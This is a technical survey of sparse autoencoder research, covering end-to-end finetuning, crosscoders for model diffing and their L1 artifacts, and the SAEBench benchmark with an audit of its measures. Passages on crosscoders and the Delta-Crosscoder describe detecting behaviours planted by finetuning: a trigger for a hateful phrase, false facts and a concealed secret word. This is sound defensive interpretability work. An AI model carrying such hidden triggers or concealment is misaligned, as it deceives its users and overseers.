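An experiment on artificial data shows that weighting errors by their effect on the output can help or hurt. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) placed 16 features in eight dimensions and used a final linear map that amplified some directions up to 100 times as much as others. An autoencoder trained on the map's outputs weights an error in the most amplified direction 10,000 times as heavily as an equal error in the least amplified one. When the features were sparse in the space before the map, these autoencoders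 matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.84 without the amplification. When the features were sparse in the output space, training on the outputs gave 0.84, compared with 0.48 without the amplification. These autoencoders weren't trained through a language model, but the results of end-to-end training should also depend on the space in which the features are sparse.

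### A short finetune instead

The compute required has limited the use of end-to-end training. Every step needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model, and researchers can't reuse stored activations for several autoencoders. Karvonen estimates that, for six autoencoders at a model's middle layer, collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much compute.

His alternative is to train on reconstruction error as usual and switch to the combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run:

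½(‖a − â‖² + α × KL)

The factor α is the ratio of the reconstruction error to the KL divergence, recomputed for every batch. This makes the two terms equal in size and keeps the total on the scale of the original loss, so an existing sparsity penalty should need little adjustment. Finetuning on the KL divergence alone gave nearly the same prediction loss but much worse reconstruction.

The finetune closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with the autoencoder in place. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at *k* = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At *k* = 20, it did worse and hadn't fully converged.

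The effects on SAEBench were mixed. ReLU autoencoders improved substantially at probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, but they got worse at removing unwanted correlations. TopK autoencoders changed less, and mostly in the opposite direction. They improved on the two erasure tests and got worse on RAVEL and at removing knowledge from the model. Karvonen suggests that ReLU autoencoders had more to gain because they start with worse reconstructions and with shrinkage.

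Much of the improvement in prediction loss seems to come from a simple correction rather than better latents. In Karvonen's tests, a rank-2 change to the autoencoder's weights, close to the smallest trainable change possible, achieved more than half of the finetune's benefit. A small linear correction after the autoencoder achieved about 60% of it, and adding that correction to the finetuned autoencoder gave almost no further improvement.

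In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained small additions to the language model's later layers so that it predicted text better from the autoencoder's reconstructions. They left the autoencoder itself unchanged. With the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, this closed 30–55% of the gap in prediction loss. The drawback is that the latents now describe a slightly altered model. But because the gap shrank while the dictionary stayed the same, a smaller gap, which is the main evidence for end-to-end training, can't by itself show that a dictionary is better.

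Chen and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders end-to-end, on the KL divergence alone. On Gemma 2 2B, this reached a prediction loss of 2.60 in 37 hours. Ordinary TopK training took 59 hours to reach the same loss and never reached 2.59. Adapting the model around an ordinary TopK autoencoder reached 2.57 in 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, end-to-end training was slower than adaptation but ended with a lower loss.

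Google DeepMind has since used the finetune on a select few of the autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Their version has an adjustable weight on the KL term.

### Why the gains of two papers don't multiply

The gated design needed about half as many active latents as a ReLU autoencoder at many sites, and so did end-to-end training. These two results come from different conditions, and Braun and colleagues didn't test a gated autoencoder, so we can't conclude that a gated autoencoder trained end-to-end would need only a quarter as many.

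The gated study found its saving on much larger models and gave its ReLU autoencoders extra latents, while Braun and colleagues used GPT-2 small and autoencoders of equal width. The studies also measured the saving at different levels of damage to the model. In the earlier Gemma-7B example, the autoencoders raised the prediction loss by about 0.49, while those in the table above raised it by at most 0.15. The ratio between two frontiers can vary with the level of damage, so a factor of two at one level may not hold at another.

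Even under matched conditions, the gains could overlap, because both methods make up for some of the damage that the L1 penalty does to the output. Gated encoders prevent shrinkage, and end-to-end training finds reconstructions that work despite it, so using one leaves less for the other to repair. Similarly, Karvonen's corrections each helped on their own but added little to one another. End-to-end training still has some benefit for designs without an L1 penalty, as Karvonen's finetune and the training times of Chen and colleagues show for TopK. Measuring how much it benefits gated autoencoders would require training them with and without it on the same model, at the same width and on the same data.

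## Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers or models

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from one layer of one model. To follow a concept from layer to layer, or to see what finetuning changed, researchers have to match latents between separately trained dictionaries, which may divide up the same activations differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues avoided this matching in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) by using a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs several sets of activations at once.

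### Shared latents, separate decoders

Let a₁, a₂, … be the activations for one token at several layers or in several models. The crosscoder adds up a reading from each source to get one activation per latent, then rebuilds every source from the same latents:

z = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

âₖ = Dₖz + cₖ

Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction dₖ for each source. If a latent has no use in one source, its direction there can shrink to length zero. Training minimises

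‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + … + λ × (sum over latents of z × (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + …))

The penalty on each latent is its activation times the sum of its decoder directions' lengths. Treating those directions as one long vector would replace that sum with √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + …). Lindsey and colleagues say the long-vector version gives a better sparsity–fidelity frontier over all layers together. They used the sum because it better isolates latents that belong to one layer or model and makes the loss comparable to that of separate autoencoders.

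This basic crosscoder reconstructs the same layers it takes as input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this design acausal, to distinguish it from causal versions that predict later layers from earlier ones, such as the cross-layer transcoders used in circuit analysis.

### Following a feature across layers

A feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers, so autoencoders trained separately on each layer learn it repeatedly. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist through five layers, and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders need 13 latents to represent these features, while an ideal crosscoder needs three.

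A crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice the training compute to reach a given loss. Its advantage was largest when active latents were counted over the whole model, because a feature that persists across layers then counts once for the crosscoder but up to 18 times for the separate autoencoders.

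Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their decoder vectors also changed direction between layers, even where the vectors remained long. A crosscoder can track a feature through these changes because it identifies the feature by the inputs on which it fires. The gradual fading is harder to interpret, because several layers may compute the feature jointly, or one layer may produce it and the next amplify it.

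A latent can also have a decoder at every layer but mostly follow just one. *fmxcoders* (2026) measures this by dividing the sum of a latent's per-layer weight norms by the largest of them. A latent confined to one layer scores 1, and a latent with equal norms at six layers scores 6. The paper proposes building the dictionary entries of all layers from shared factors, so a training update at one layer also affects the others.

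The sources can also be snapshots of one model during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) use crosscoders this way to track how features emerge. The second also switches latents off at each snapshot to measure how much they contribute to correct answers.

### Comparing a model with its finetuned version

Finetuning turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Model diffing is the study of what such a step changes inside the model. With a crosscoder, the obvious method is to compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder directions:

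r = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two lengths))

A latent whose base and chat directions have equal length has r = 0.5. If the base direction has length zero, r is 1, which should mean that the concept exists only in the chat model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by their relative length in the two models: base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own. Some of these were easy to understand, but most were not, and the researchers described the results as preliminary. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* also found three groups for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

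### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a concept can be present in the base model even when its base direction has length zero. The L1 penalty can produce this zero length in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model does use. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, along the same direction, and a latent fires at strength 1 whenever the feature is present. If *x* and *y* are the lengths of the latent's chat and base decoders, the loss on these inputs is

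(1 − x)² + (0.3 − y)² + λ(x + y)

Without a penalty, the best decoder lengths are 1 for the chat model and 0.3 for the base model. This gives r = 0.85, so the latent doesn't count as chat-only under the usual cutoff of 0.9. With λ = 0.8, the penalty shortens each decoder by λ/2 = 0.4, down to a minimum of zero. The chat length falls to 0.6 and the base length to 0, so r = 1 and the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

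Under the long-vector penalty with the same λ, the best lengths are about 0.62 and 0.19. Both have shrunk by the same proportion, so r is still 0.85. Summing the lengths therefore produces clean groups partly by erasing weak directions.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. When one shared latent with two decoders of length 1 fires at strength 1, it adds a sparsity penalty of λ × (1 + 1). Two separate latents, each with one decoder of length 1, add λ × 1 + λ × 1 when both fire at strength 1, which is the same total. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

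Splitting can even save dictionary space. Suppose the base and chat models use the same direction for a concept, but on some inputs it is active in only one of them. A clear description needs three latents: one for inputs where both models use the concept, one for inputs where only the base model does, and one for inputs where only the chat model does. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, one per model. The chat-only latent then also fires on many inputs where the base model uses the concept.

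### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and measure how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They look for the factor β that minimises

sum over inputs of ‖β × z × d_chat − a_base‖²

which has the solution

β_base = (sum of z × (d_chat · a_base)) / (‖d_chat‖² × sum of z²)

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio β_base / β_chat. This ratio should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for a concept that both models use equally. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.3/0.6 and β_chat is 1/0.6, so the ratio is 0.3, the feature's true relative strength.

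Repeating the calculation with other targets in place of the activations distinguishes the two faults. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents, and it is high if the concept is missing from the base reconstruction. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions and is high if other latents already represent the concept for the base model.

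| Supposedly chat-only latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, as in the example | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, with exact reconstruction | 0 | 1 |

They count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are judgement calls, since a new concept's direction can overlap with older features and raise the ratios slightly.

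### How many chat-only latents survived

In their main experiment, Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. In the table, a finetuned-only latent counts as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

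| Models compared | L1: finetuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: finetuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

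On Gemma, 1,044 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents passed this test, but only 13 met the stricter standard of having both ratios below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents that met the stricter standard, so it had more chat-specific latents as well as fewer false ones. But the usual decoder-length cutoff of r ≥ 0.9 picked out only 134 latents, so it missed at least 167 of the 301. In the last two rows, no BatchTopK latents were labeled chat-only, so none were labeled incorrectly.

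The L1 crosscoder also had direct signs of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only latent and one base-only latent with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

BatchTopK helps with both faults. It puts no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and a split feature uses two of them where a shared latent would be one.

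#### The causal test

To check whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added each latent's chat direction, scaled by the latent's activation, to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the output's KL divergence from the chat model's normal output over 512 conversations. If the latents capture what finetuning changed, adding them should reduce this divergence.

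With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens the researchers measured. They captured the behavioural difference about equally well, but differed in whether decoder length could identify the latents responsible. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative length and split them into halves. On the early tokens, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. For the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, the upper half did no better than the lower half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling identified a half that closed nearly as much of the gap as BatchTopK's best half. A user with an L1 crosscoder can therefore use latent scaling to recover much of the lost information without retraining.

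Many of the BatchTopK latents had clear meanings. One fired when a user stated something false, another fired on questions about the model's own experiences, and several fired on different reasons for refusing a request. Adding the direction of a latent for harmful requests made the chat model refuse to explain how to make cheese. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

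The crosscoders still missed a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation they failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than their reconstructions did. All of these experiments used the middle layers of fairly small models.

### How these faults compare with shrinkage and absorption

Complete shrinkage follows the same λ/2 arithmetic as shrinkage in an ordinary autoencoder, but rescaling can't undo it. One model's decoder vector for a latent can shrink to zero while the other model's vector keeps the latent in use. A user who compares the vectors' lengths then draws the wrong conclusion about what finetuning did.

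Latent decoupling looks more like absorption. In both, a latent can misrepresent where a concept occurs even when the reconstruction is perfect, because another latent covers the missing cases. But absorption reduces the number of active latents while decoupling increases it, so BatchTopK can fix decoupling but not absorption.

There seem to be no published measurements of absorption or hedging in crosscoders, although both should occur. Absorption could hide a real difference between models. Suppose a general feature exists in both models, and finetuning adds a narrower one that appears only together with it. When both features are present at strength 1, two clean latents cost 3λ, with 2λ for the general latent, which writes to both models, and λ for the narrow one. If the narrow latent takes over the general direction in both models, its decoder lengths are √2 for the chat model and 1 for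 the base model, and the cost falls to about 2.41λ. Its relative length r is then about 0.65 instead of 1, and its scaling ratio is 0.5, so it would not count as clearly chat-specific on either test.

Hedging could cause the opposite error. If finetuning changes how strongly two features are correlated, a hedged latent's chat and base directions may differ even though the concept itself has the same direction in both models.

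#### Crowded latents and dead ones

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, studied a problem related to hedging. In their L1 crosscoders, model-exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of these exclusive latents responded to several unrelated things. The researchers suspect this happens because latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 1 in each model it is used for, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. Each time it fires, a shared latent then lowers the total loss by 1.2 and an exclusive one by only 0.6, so the exclusive latent has to fire twice as often to lower the loss as much, which it can do by covering several features.

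Experiments on artificial data supported this. Exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but more often with 700 features and 1,024 latents. As in hedging, the mixing appears when the dictionary has little spare capacity, but here the features that share a latent needn't be correlated.

One remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as explicitly shared, with the same decoder direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 10–20% of the usual one. These latents capture much of what the models share. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase in response to a trigger, most latents exclusive to one model then had a single meaning, and about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour.

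Dead latents seem to be a smaller problem, though the evidence is limited. In the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, 7.8% of latents were dead. Minder and colleagues used the auxiliary loss for BatchTopK, and on Llama 3.1 8B they also lowered *k* gradually from 1,000 to 200 to keep latents from dying. Nobody appears to have compared death rates in crosscoders and ordinary autoencoders under matched conditions.

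### Crosscoders that reserve space for differences

BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error more than one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues selected active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of chat-specific latents did not.

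Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, some latents can read from and write to model A only, some model B only, and the rest are shared. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these errors for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

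Because the design fixes the other model's decoder at zero, a zero length no longer shows that a latent is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity by steering. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models. They scored a latent as exclusive if another language model judged that the translated direction had a different effect. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures, the reserved latents scored higher than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. The reserved latents included several for pro-Chinese-government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the Chinese-government latent.

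Narrow finetuning is a harder case, because it changes the activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(a_ft − a_base) − (D_ft − D_base)z‖²

Here "ft" stands for the finetuned model. Only the non-shared latents, 80% of the dictionary, can contribute to this prediction, so the shared latents can't represent the change. The training data also include each model's answers to the same general prompts, which makes the difference easier to detect.

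They tested the design on ten finetuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Finetuning had planted false facts in some models, harmful tendencies in others, and a secret word to conceal in others. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative length and consistently found some whose direction changed the planted behaviour when added or subtracted. The variance explained was within one or two percentage points of a standard crosscoder's, and there were usually no more dead latents. The training data included the finetuning data by default where available, but leaving out the finetuning data made no qualitative difference. The design matched the Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses no dictionary.

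### Simpler ways to compare models

A dictionary used only to find differences between two models doesn't have to represent the features they share. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the difference between the chat and base models' activations. A feature with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out, so it takes up no latents.

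In the causal test on Gemma 2 2B, this difference autoencoder's full reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in the chat model's output, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary. Dumas and colleagues also applied latent scaling to an autoencoder trained on the chat model alone. They found more chat-specific latents than in the crosscoder, and these latents were easy to interpret.

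But the difference autoencoder loses some information. In the shrinkage example, the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, so the difference is 0.7. A new feature of strength 0.7 would produce the same difference. To tell a new concept from an amplified one, a user still has to examine the base model. Crosscoders have a similar problem. Minder and colleagues say that theirs can't distinguish a concept learned in finetuning from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

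Another method, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, starts from an autoencoder for the base model and finetunes it separately on the new data and on the new model. Comparing the results shows which latents changed because of the new data and which changed because of the new model. This distinction is less clear with a crosscoder.

Comparing models' outputs may be enough for some purposes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an autoencoder-based method with one in which a language model describes behavioural differences in words. An improved version of the language-model method performed about as well and typically found more abstract differences. An auditor could therefore start with the language-model method to learn how two models behave differently, and train a dictionary to learn which internal directions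 cause the difference.

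## SAEBench: seven designs on eight measures, and an audit of the measures

The developers of each design tested it on models and tasks they chose. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead trained seven designs the same way and scored them all on the same eight measures. Other groups have since adopted the benchmark, including Bussmann and colleagues, who used it to show Matryoshka's low absorption, and Jin and colleagues, who used it for C2R.

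David Chanin, who led the studies of absorption and hedging, also helped build SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited five of the eight measures and advised researchers to stop using two of them, the erasure tests that supplied part of the evidence for Matryoshka.

### Training seven designs alike

The seven designs are ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, and p-annealing. P-annealing starts training with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active latents.

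Karvonen and colleagues trained each design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a model less than a tenth of the size. They used about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640, which gives 252 combinations of model, design, width and L0. Designs with a sparsity penalty hit the L0 targets only roughly, and the results cover values from 20 to about 1,000. Every autoencoder saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score. But each combination was trained only once, so the results don't show how much a score would change with another random start.

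### What the eight measures test

Four of the measures are fairly simple:

- **Loss recovered** is the measure of fidelity from the gated study.
- **Automated interpretability** uses GPT-4o mini to describe a latent from texts on which it fires. The model then has to pick out the texts that activate the latent from a set of 14, ten of them chosen at random. The score is its accuracy over 1,000 latents. For a rare latent, answering "no" every time would already be right about 71% of the time, so useful scores lie in a narrow band above that.
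- **k-sparse probing** is the 35-task test from the Matryoshka study. The classifier reads only the k most relevant latents, and the main results use a single one.
- **Unlearning** tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge. It finds latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how far accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

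#### Absorption

SAEBench keeps the first-letter task but no longer switches latents off to see whether the model's answer changes. It measures instead which latents write the letter's direction. For each word whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly, let *m* be the amount of that direction written by the letter's main latents, and *o* the amount written by other latents. If the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the word's score is

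o / (o + m)

Otherwise the score is zero. Suppose the activation for "short" contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction. If the main latent contributes 2 of them and the latent for "short" contributes 6, the score is 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. The autoencoder's absorption score is the average over all the words.

This version works at every layer and also counts cases where several latents share the missing direction. It is less strict than the original because the published settings don't require the other latents to align closely with the letter's direction or to supply a minimum share of it, so small accidental overlaps also count as absorption. These overlaps probably don't explain the results, because they should add up as more latents fire, whereas absorption scores fall as L0 rises.

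#### RAVEL

One RAVEL edit is meant to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other outputs about Paris. The procedure encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris. A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The model then completes sentences about Paris from the edited activation. The cause score measures how often it now names Japan as the country, and the isolation score measures how often its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

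The test covers three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. A supervised method that learns its own directions for the same edits scored 0.87, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

#### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

For the two erasure tests, Karvonen and colleagues report their main results with 20 latents set to zero, about as many as a person could inspect by hand.

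Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. In one example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The procedure finds the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, removes them, and tests the original classifier on balanced data. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

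If the biased classifier is 62% accurate, an unbiased one is 92% accurate, and removal raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 74%, the score is (74 − 62)/(92 − 62) = 0.4. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the products, the misleading signal is whether a review is positive.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works without correlated labels. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as attorney, architect and dentist, then removes the latents most important for one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If the attorney probe loses ten percentage points and the others lose one on average, the score is 0.09.

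Absorption and hedging should both lower these scores. If latents for individual names have absorbed "female", removing 20 gender latents leaves much of the gender information in place. If hedging has mixed part of "nurse" into a gender latent, removing that latent also damages the profession signal. The absorption score doesn't detect hedging, so SCR and TPP were the benchmark's most direct tests of whether latents separate correlated concepts.

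### How the designs ranked

BatchTopK had the best reconstruction at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs did about equally well, and only p-annealing and ReLU were still clearly worse.

This ranking did not predict the other scores well. The gated design recovered more of the loss than p-annealing but had more absorption. Matryoshka was fifth on the frontier, yet with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B it scored best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at L0 values of 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues report that it beat the other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Above an L0 of 200, it was often no better than the other designs.

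Matryoshka's lead is least certain in probing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) call it only "near best" on that measure in *SAEBench*, a web post about the beta version that they later updated. They also write that Matryoshka's advantages may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. Probing scores barely differed between designs, although every autoencoder beat the 0.65 scored by a probe on a single entry of the activation vector.

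The five designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction (gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealing) were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark's measures. The ReLU autoencoder did worse than every other design on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. However, ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores of any design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing works best at an L0 of about 200, so part of their advantage may come from the sparsity level.

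The beta version had shown less absorption in ReLU autoencoders than in TopK and JumpReLU ones. After the group improved the ReLU training recipe, ReLU had the most absorption of any design. They believe that many latents in the first ReLU autoencoders were dead, which made the score look good. A dead latent can't absorb anything, so a low absorption score means little unless most of the dictionary is alive.

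#### Wider dictionaries

Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design. Absorption got worse in every design except Matryoshka, where the change was minor. SCR scores also fell with width in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka.

SCR scores could be falling with width just because a fixed number of removed latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by removing between 5 and 500 latents, and most designs still got worse with width. They suspect that concepts split or get absorbed into more latents as the dictionary grows. ReLU also improved with width in this more detailed comparison, but it started from the lowest scores of any design, so an upward trend alone doesn't show that a dictionary separates concepts well.

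SAEBench evaluated the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use JumpReLU, at widths of up to a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Absorption, SCR and TPP all got worse as the autoencoders widened, while reconstruction and interpretability kept improving.

#### Sparsity, unlearning and the smaller model

No L0 was best on every measure. A low L0 tended to improve automated interpretability scores, while a high L0 tended to improve reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduce absorption. SCR and probing scores were often best in between. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They did not expect RAVEL and TPP scores to be best at values above 400, and suggest this happens because very sparse autoencoders have to combine several concepts in each active latent. SCR scores did not follow this pattern, even though SCR tests nearly the same thing as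 TPP.

The unlearning results give little basis for comparing the designs. ReLU performed about as well as the newer ones, and Gemma 2 2B answered well enough to be worth testing on only one of the available question sets. Gemma Scope autoencoders, whatever their width, scored close to zero at the latest layer tested in each model and did best at earlier layers. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) retrained four of the designs on 5 to 500 million tokens and found that unlearning was the measure most sensitive to the choice of settings.

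On Pythia-160M, the designs' relative performance on reconstruction was similar to that on Gemma, but the patterns for absorption, probing, SCR and TPP were substantially different. Matryoshka no longer had an advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model this small represents professions, demographics and spelling too weakly for these tests to work. That is plausible, but it means the benchmark's evidence for Matryoshka comes from only one layer of one model.

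### The audit

Chanin proposed that when nobody knows the model's true features, a good measure should give nearly the same score if someone repeats the evaluation, give better scores as an autoencoder trains, and tell different autoencoders apart. On artificial data, where the true features are known, it should also give better dictionaries higher scores. He tested automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing, and a newer form of probing that SAEBench's developers added after publication, with 113 tasks instead of 35. He left out absorption because it measures one fault rather than overall quality, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

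#### Repeating the evaluation

The first test evaluated one public Gemma Scope autoencoder, with about 65,000 latents, five times with different random seeds. The autoencoder never changed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the measure.

The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. With only five runs to estimate the noise, a difference must be at least 2.78 times its standard deviation to be reliable at the 95% level, or about 3.9 times the standard deviation of one score. The table applies this rule to autoencoders evaluated once each.

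| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 35 tasks, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.263 | 0.008 | about 0.03 |
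| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.045 | 0.016 | about 0.06 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP does worst. With 50 latents removed, the standard deviation is 23% of the average score. With 20 removed, the setting used for SAEBench's main results, it is 36%. The smallest reliable difference is then larger than the score, so a second autoencoder would have to score more than twice as high for a single comparison to show that it was better. SCR is much steadier, with a standard deviation of 3% of its average at the same setting.

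#### Following autoencoders through training

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved with training. After the first 100 million tokens, TPP fell in all four autoencoders when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell in both BatchTopK autoencoders even when the test removed only ten. In the sparser of the two, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the rest of training. That is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

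Karvonen and colleagues had also scored autoencoders during training and found that, on many measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens. The trends Chanin reports start after that point, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad measure, since it implies that training makes the autoencoder worse. That reasoning may not hold for SCR, because longer training may make a BatchTopK autoencoder worse at keeping concepts in a few latents. The 2024 web post reported that absorption increases with training time, and Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. With ten latents removed, SCR fell in the BatchTopK autoencoders but not in the Matryoshka ones, as this explanation would predict. It accounts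 less easily for the declines with 50 or more latents removed, which also occurred in the Matryoshka autoencoders.

Chanin next compared much more similar SAEs, training four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many prefixes each training step used, with three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of live latents, two came from the 113-task version of probing, and one was RAVEL. On nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, a different variant scored best in each of the three random starts. Chanin notes that chance alone would often produce this pattern, so it illustrates the noise but doesn't prove it.

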